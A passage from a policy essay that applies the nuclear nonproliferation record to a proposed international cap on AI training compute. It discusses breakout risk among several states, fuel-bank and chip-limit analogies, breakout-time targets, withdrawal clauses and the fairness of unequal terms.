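States would not decide independently, however, because one breakout could prompt others. If each breakout had a 20% chance of leading any particular other state to follow, the first would lead directly to an average of 0.2 more in a group of two states and 1.8 more in a group of ten, and those could prompt others. The larger group is therefore more likely to have both a first breakout and a chain of them.

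Several states could also break out for the same reason. Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010) suggests that countries such as Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Taiwan might seek nuclear weapons if an American debate about disarmament convinced them that they could no longer rely on the United States. The collapse of a compute cap would be a similar shock, because it would free every state at once.

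The number of states matters less for the chance of a first breakout when breakouts have shared causes. Suppose the cap has a 2% chance each year of collapsing for everyone, and each state adds a 0.5% chance of breaking out on its own. The annual chance of at least one breakout is then about 3% with two states and 7% with ten. Having five times as many states slightly more than doubles the risk here, but more than quadruples it in the table. If the cap does collapse, however, ten states are free to race instead of two.

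Having more rivals might also make each state less willing to break out. In a race between equally matched states, each has a one-in-two chance of finishing first if there are two states and a one-in-ten chance if there are ten, a fivefold drop. For ten states to be no riskier than two, p would have to fall from 2% to 0.4%, which is also about fivefold. So if governments' willingness to break out were proportional to their chance of winning, the number of states would make almost no difference to the overall risk.

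But governments may also break out because they fear being left behind, and this fear increases with the number of rivals. If p is 2%, the chance that at least one rival breaks out in a given year is 2% for a state with one rival and 17% for a state with nine. The formula can't show whether the smaller prize or the greater fear would matter more.

### How many threshold states built the bomb

The nuclear record gives a rough idea of p, and it is lower than many officials expected. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud recounts how President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight that might have the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built it, but the other four (Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden) never did. India tested a device in 1974,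 and a year later the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear powers. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since India's test.

That is three countries in 52 years. If about a dozen unarmed states had working enrichment or reprocessing plants at any one time, the rate is about 0.5% per state per year. The dozen is a guess based on the peak of 22 countries in 1987, some of which already had the bomb. At that rate, the chance of at least one new nuclear state in a given year would be about 1% with two threshold states and 5% with ten.

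Breakout from the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been rarer still. Of those three countries, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a bomb. South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. Iraq, Libya and Syria ran illicit programmes while they were members, but none succeeded.

A different count is less reassuring. Of the 33 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing technology, 20 became able to produce enough material for at least one weapon, and 10 of those built weapons. These figures probably overstate how tempting it is to build weapons once a state can, because several countries built their plants in order to make bombs. States would have commercial reasons to train at a compute cap, so a smaller share of them might intend to exceed it from the start.

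### Whether one bomb leads to another

Some countries built nuclear weapons because a rival had them. The Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko later wrote that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb, because he knew Truman would not give up the American one. Pakistan followed India. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later its prime minister, said Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get a bomb.

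In other cases the chain stopped. Egypt did not follow Israel, despite Nasser's threat. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reassure the government. Japan's foreign minister, Taro Aso, said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons, because the US alliance would work. These examples suggest that a new bomb mostly affects the owner's rivals, and that a strong ally can keep a rival from responding in kind. Fuhrmann adds that a latent state can set off an arms race before it has a bomb if it rushes to build one, but not if it shows restraint.

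India's test even strengthened the barriers to proliferation. Robichaud describes how exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under inspection and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States renewed its guarantees to allies that gave up the nuclear option, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. So a breakout can lead other states to tighten an agreement as well as abandon it.

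But these measures took years to arrange, and there was time for them because Pakistan and the others also needed years to build a bomb. A well-equipped state could respond to a breach of a compute cap by completing a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 17 weeks. A government could reassure an ally in that time, as Rice did within days, but it could hardly negotiate a new system of export controls.

### Why most of them stopped

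Robichaud gives four main reasons why so few countries built the bomb: security guarantees, international controls, sanctions and force, and a norm against nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann adds that latency itself gives countries somewhere to stop. They can get some of the benefits of a bomb without paying the full price, and he thinks that more of them would have built one if latency had been worthless. These explanations carry over to a compute cap unevenly:

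| Reason for stopping short of the bomb | Counterpart under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Partial, because it addresses military fears but not commercial motives |
| The treaty, inspections and export controls | Strong against states that still need chips, weaker against those that have them |
| Sanctions and the threat of force | Partial, because some sanctions work too slowly |
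| A norm against nuclear weapons | Weak so far |
| Latency as a place to stop | Fairly strong, but larger models also have commercial value |

Under a compute cap, the United States could promise to defend an ally against a rival that broke out. But the ally might also want larger models for its own economy, and the United States could not offer new ones above the limit.

Controls on chips resemble controls on nuclear exports, and Robichaud identifies computing power as the most likely choke point for AI. Nuclear controls worked mostly by keeping countries from reaching the threshold. A state with 100,000 chips has already reached it. Cutting off its supply would weaken it as its chips wore out, but the breakout would be over long before then.

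Robichaud says the norm may have been the most important reason in the nuclear case. It is also the hardest to reproduce. It grew partly out of what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has had no comparable disaster, and it has civilian uses that most governments want. Robichaud hopes for a norm of precaution around self-improving AI, but many people would first have to believe that larger models are dangerous.

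A state at the cap would have good reasons to stop there, since it could sell and use the best permitted models without risking sanctions. But a larger model may be more useful to the same customers, whereas turning plutonium into bombs doesn't generate any more electricity. Companies would therefore be tempted to exceed the cap even if their governments were content to stay at it. If a state has several companies at the cap, each is a possible source of breakout, so n in the formula could be larger than the number of states.

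Fuhrmann also finds that countries rarely commit fully to building a bomb and then stop. Most of those that seemed to change their minds had been hedging all along. This suggests that the number of governments that decide to break out matters more than the number that could. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) similarly argues that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the quantity or quality of weapons.

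### One defection or a general race

The consequences of a breach of the cap would depend mostly on which state committed it. If a late entrant with few chips broke the cap, the leading states could respond much as they have to North Korea, with sanctions and pressure, and still keep to the cap themselves.

In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell conceded that if a country like Russia violated an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Similarly, if the United States or China exceeded a compute cap, the other would probably follow, unless it feared the larger models more than it feared its rival. Smaller states would then have little reason to keep complying.

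This would look like a general race, but states with few chips would be too slow to take much part in it. The serious competitors would be the states with large stocks of chips. There could be far fewer of these than states at the cap, though their number would grow during a long agreement that let everyone keep buying chips. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing as a warning about the spread of chips than about the spread of permitted models.

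Small states could still make a collapse worse by stealing the models that the leaders trained. If ten governments rather than two were trying to steal the strongest model, it would be less likely to stay in one country.

A larger group would also make it harder to repair the agreement. Governments could answer a breach by raising the cap for everyone instead of abandoning it, a possible counterpart to Schelling's idea of a joint, inspected rearmament. Two leading states might do this within weeks. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, expect nuclear arms reductions to be harder to negotiate among many countries than between two, because there are more interests to satisfy and more histories of hostility. A new cap would probably be harder to negotiate among many countries too, and some of them would already be training beyond the old cap during the negotiations.

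## Letting late entrants reach the cap while keeping breakout slow

Many late entrants may only want to use good AI models, and would not need the means to exceed the cap. An agreement that gave them access to such models could spread the benefits of AI while creating fewer threshold states. Governments have tried for decades to do the same with nuclear power by offering reactor fuel to countries that might otherwise build enrichment or reprocessing plants.

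### Reactor fuel without enrichment plants

A country with reactors needs a steady supply of enriched uranium, which it can buy from abroad. Its government may still want its own enrichment plant in case suppliers cut it off during a political dispute. In 2003 ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for international control of these plants. The Arms Control Association's *Reforming the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes the twelve proposals that governments, the nuclear industry and a nonprofit had made by June 2007.

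One was a fuel bank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million towards it in 2006 if governments added $100 million. The IAEA opened the bank in Kazakhstan in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to power a large city for three years. A country can buy from the bank only if its usual supply has failed in exceptional circumstances and the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there. Buyers do not have to give up enrichment. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant hosting the bank said nobody had requested fuel.

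The bank could still have been useful, since insurance can reassure people who never claim on it, but it probably changed few decisions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that the ordinary enrichment market was already reliable, so buyers had little need of a backup.

Joint ownership has a longer record. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco by treaty in the early 1970s and built enrichment plants in all three countries. Urenco became a major supplier, and neither the Netherlands nor Germany has built a bomb. If either wanted to, it would have to seize a plant from its partners, and they would notice. But the plant would already be on its territory, so joint ownership makes breakout politically harder without making it technically much slower. It also didn't keep the technology secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor,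 took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk keeps foreign partners further from the technology. They can own shares and buy enriched uranium, but the centrifuges are a "black box" to them. Kazakhstan bought 10% of the shares in 2007. The plant is in Russia, so a partner can't seize it but has to trust Russia to keep supplying enriched uranium. To avoid this dependence, Germany proposed a new plant under IAEA supervision, on extraterritorial land in a country without its own enrichment, but nobody built it.

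The United States has also tried to make nuclear trade conditional on giving up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess and accepted stricter inspections, terms known as the "gold standard" (Arms Control Association, *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*). The agreement Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 requires neither the promise nor the inspections. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) reports that it could allow enrichment to just under 20% on Saudi soil. According to AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group critical of the deal, a two-year feasibility study would come first. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says the agreement is expected to take effect in December.

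Saudi Arabia signed an understanding with Washington in 2008 to rely on the fuel market instead of developing such technology, but the pledge lasted less than twenty years. The Emirates' agreement also entitles them to ask for terms as good as their neighbours', so an exception for Saudi Arabia could lead to one for the Emirates.

### Why many states kept the right to enrich

The United States originally wanted members of its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, launched in 2006, to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, but it dropped the demand. Several governments suspected that the existing suppliers were trying to form a cartel. South Africa said that non-supplier countries might still want to enrich on a small scale or for research, and Brazil and Japan hoped to become suppliers. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023) also lists fears of political manipulation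 and of a new system of export controls.

Governments also disagreed about what they would be giving up. According to an essay published by the Century Foundation, the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rejected proposals by Spain, Romania, Brazil and Mexico to name the entire fuel cycle as a right. But Scheinman (2004) writes in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that supporters of Article IV understood it from the beginning to cover all fuel-cycle activities.

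Whatever the law said, the offer was a poor bargain for many countries. They would give up an option, perhaps permanently, in return for fuel they could already buy. The Emirates accepted to get American nuclear technology, which suggests that a state needs to gain something it could not easily get elsewhere.

### Access to models instead of training

The closest AI equivalent of buying reactor fuel is using a model over the internet while its owner keeps the weights and chips. A late entrant could use the best permitted models this way without owning any training chips. To break out by training, it would have to buy chips and build a data centre, which would take at least eight months on the earlier figures and probably much longer.

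The late entrant would bear most of the burden. Its supplier might read its queries, raise the price or end the service during a dispute. If supply were cut off, a reactor could usually run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, but a hosted model would stop at once. Even the MIRI draft offers little reassurance, because it lets non-members rent monitored chips in member states, but Scher and colleagues say that members could also ban this, along with access to AI models.

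States could reassure a late entrant by giving it a copy of a permitted model to run on its own small cluster. This would save it very little of the work of breaking out. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP takes only 0.1% of the operations in a run of 10^27, whereas uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had 73% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Sharing permitted models may therefore be safer than sharing reactor fuel, at least under a low cap. Under a high cap, the permitted models might be good enough at AI research to shorten the recipient's breakout considerably.

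Models that already exceed the cap would be more dangerous to share. An agreement could put their weights under joint guard or require their destruction, though a hidden copy might survive. Under either measure, the leading developers would lose control of their most valuable products.

### Limits on chips and data centres

Limiting how many chips a state may own affects breakout time more directly. On the same assumptions as the earlier chip arithmetic, a state could have this many H100s if the smallest dangerous training run is to take two or three years:

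| Smallest dangerous run | Chips for a two-year run | Chips for a three-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 110 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | 11,000 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 160,000 | 110,000 |

If the dangerous level were 10^27 FLOP, a state with 100,000 chips would have to give up 84% of them to meet the two-year target, while a late entrant with 2,000 chips could buy more. The rule would therefore mainly burden the leaders, and it would limit how many customers they could serve, because the same chips run existing models. An agreement could count only chips with fast connections, but a state might be able to replace slow cabling within months, so this would not guarantee that breakout takes two years.

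Under the MIRI draft, members could generally sell each other AI chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave with factories that could keep replacing its chips.

Governments could also change who controls the chips. Scher and colleagues mention, without adopting them, three possibilities: data centres in third countries that could confiscate the chips of a state that left, switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Any of these could make breakout as slow for a well-equipped state as for one with no chips, provided the state could not retrieve the hardware or disable the locks. Great powers would be reluctant to let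 a rival switch off computers their economies depend on, though smaller states might have less choice.

Monitored data centres on a state's own territory are easier to accept and help other states notice a breakout sooner, but they don't slow it. Judging by Gan's model, the cost of this earlier detection could rise until the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

A lower cap does little to lengthen a forbidden run. A state with 100,000 H100s needs 17 weeks for 10^27 FLOP whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^26. A lower cap would help indirectly, because developers would have less experience of large runs and weaker models to assist their research, but it would also burden everyone who wanted better models.

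### A cap set by breakout time

The September 2026 essay that favours basing the cap on breakout time combines several of these measures. It takes the one-year target of the 2015 Iran deal as a precedent but recommends at least two to three years for AI. This is the time a state would need to get from the permitted level to AI that can either improve itself without human help or enable people to carry out mass-casualty biological attacks.

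The longer target leaves a margin for error. AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment, and the author wants to be confident that the real breakout time is at least a year, which would give slow institutions a chance to react. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one, governments could still respond, but the same proportional error on a one-year target would leave them only four months. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings annually.

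Overseers could reach the target breakout time by restricting models, chips or both. In the essay's example, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

The overseers could also tighten the limits later. If the best permitted model is 20% more powerful than its predecessor and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient, the overseers might order the newer model destroyed and allow only the older one. If someone instead released a model above the limit for anyone to download, the overseers could reduce the computing capacity each organisation may hold.

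The essay's estimates show how hard the target would be to reach. It estimates that fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates, and that the best downloadable models are six to eight months behind the leading private ones. It proposes destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Even if every private model were destroyed, developers would still have the downloadable ones, which are about 18 to 32 months from full self-improvement. Researchers would also remember how they had made the lost progress. Governments would therefore need strict chip limits as well to be confident that breakout would take two to three years.

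### Whether anyone could estimate it

Suppose inspectors limit a state's chips so that a dangerous run would take three years with today's algorithms. The state could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before it started. If a run takes T years today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of k each year, a state that waits w years will have the model after:

w + T / k^w years

Choosing the best time to start, and using the range of efficiency gains that Barnett collected, gives these totals:

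| Time with today's algorithms | Threefold gain each year | Sixtyfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 24 months | 10 months |

The essay's margin nearly holds up here, since an estimate of three years leaves at least ten months. However, the state would do nothing forbidden while it waited, so inspectors could hope to detect only the run itself, which would last about 11 months with a threefold gain and 3 months with a sixtyfold gain. These figures assume the state can use new algorithms immediately, and a ban on research might slow progress. Inspectors could also lower the chip limit as algorithms improved, but not in response to improvements a state kept secret.

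A larger problem is that no one knows how much compute a dangerous run needs. If it needs a tenth of the estimate, a run expected to take three years would take less than four months, and a threefold margin can't cover a tenfold error. The estimates are still useful for comparing rules, since fewer chips mean a slower breakout whatever the dangerous level is, but no one knows enough to promise two years in a treaty.

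Lowering the limits would also be politically difficult. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could refuse in order to protect its own best model.

### Leaving the agreement

A signatory might also leave the agreement legally because a state outside it was catching up. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute cap, while some states with a weaker but real ability to develop AI have not. One of these outsiders gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The signatories would want to be free to exceed the cap before the outsider could overtake them.

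Finke uses this scenario to set the recommended notice period at four months, the record time for building a frontier data centre. That is shorter than the notice required by about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. The period would need to be shorter if construction sped up, but could be longer if the signatories could reliably prevent or predict the outsider's build-up.

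Other members would get the same four months of warning when a leading state decided to leave. Another well-equipped state could prepare to train at the same time, but a late entrant with 2,000 chips could do very little. The MIRI draft's twelve months, with the surrender of large clusters, would protect the remaining members much better. But a state that feared being overtaken by an outsider would have good reason not to hand over its chips.

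If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. This is a reason to bring late entrants into the agreement early, even if that gives them better access to AI. But a right to withdraw might be hard to exclude completely. Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release states from a treaty under international law.

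The recommended agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing to exceed it.

### Warning without a limit

Governments that cannot agree on a cap might still agree to tell each other about large training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare in advance any run above a certain size and allow it to be monitored. The agreement would not limit how large a run could be.

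This requires less of both sides than a cap does, and it lets late entrants keep catching up. It could also prevent a costly emergency response to a rival's unexpected breakthrough. Daley thinks it is most plausible if neither country expects a small lead to last. A leader that expected a permanent advantage would have no reason to warn its rival.

Monitoring might still reveal more than a government wants. Inspectors checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres do military work. Restricting what they see leaves more doubt about compliance, so the other side demands more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

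The warning also has to come before the run ends. Daley writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", so he wants monitoring during training and penalties agreed in advance. Even then, such an agreement would not slow anyone down. It could help governments that mainly fear being surprised, but it would help those that fear the models themselves only if the warning gave them time to negotiate a limit.

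### The fairness objection

Rules that let some states own large data centres while others rent access would preserve the present order. Critics say the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits five nuclear powers, does much the same. According to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017), some states without nuclear weapons also see the nuclear fuel market, which the nuclear powers and a few close allies dominate, as a distortion of the treaty's Article IV.

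The MIRI draft is open to the same criticism. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members. A late entrant would also need both countries' inspectors to approve its larger permitted runs, and either country might have commercial or political reasons to refuse.

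A government that thought this unfair might build in secret, and a small data centre would be the easiest to hide. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips in one place would probbe fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but less than four months for one of 10^25.

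The main reply is that a compute cap, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bind the leaders too. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their draft. They also argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so late entrants would gain as much safety as the leaders. This is a good reply to governments that share their fear, but a weak one to governments that think the danger is exaggerated and see two rich countries protecting their position.

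The nuclear record is somewhat reassuring. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms, and few members have tried to build a bomb in secret. But many kept the right to enrich, so the fact that they accepted one unequal rule doesn't mean they would accept every other.

A fairer agreement would have to require more of the leading states. It could guarantee late entrants a supply of permitted models that no single country could cut off, give them seats on the council and apply the same chip limit to everyone. The common chip limit would also do the most to slow the states that could break out fastest. But it would require the United States and China to give up far more than anyone else, and the agreement could not work without them.
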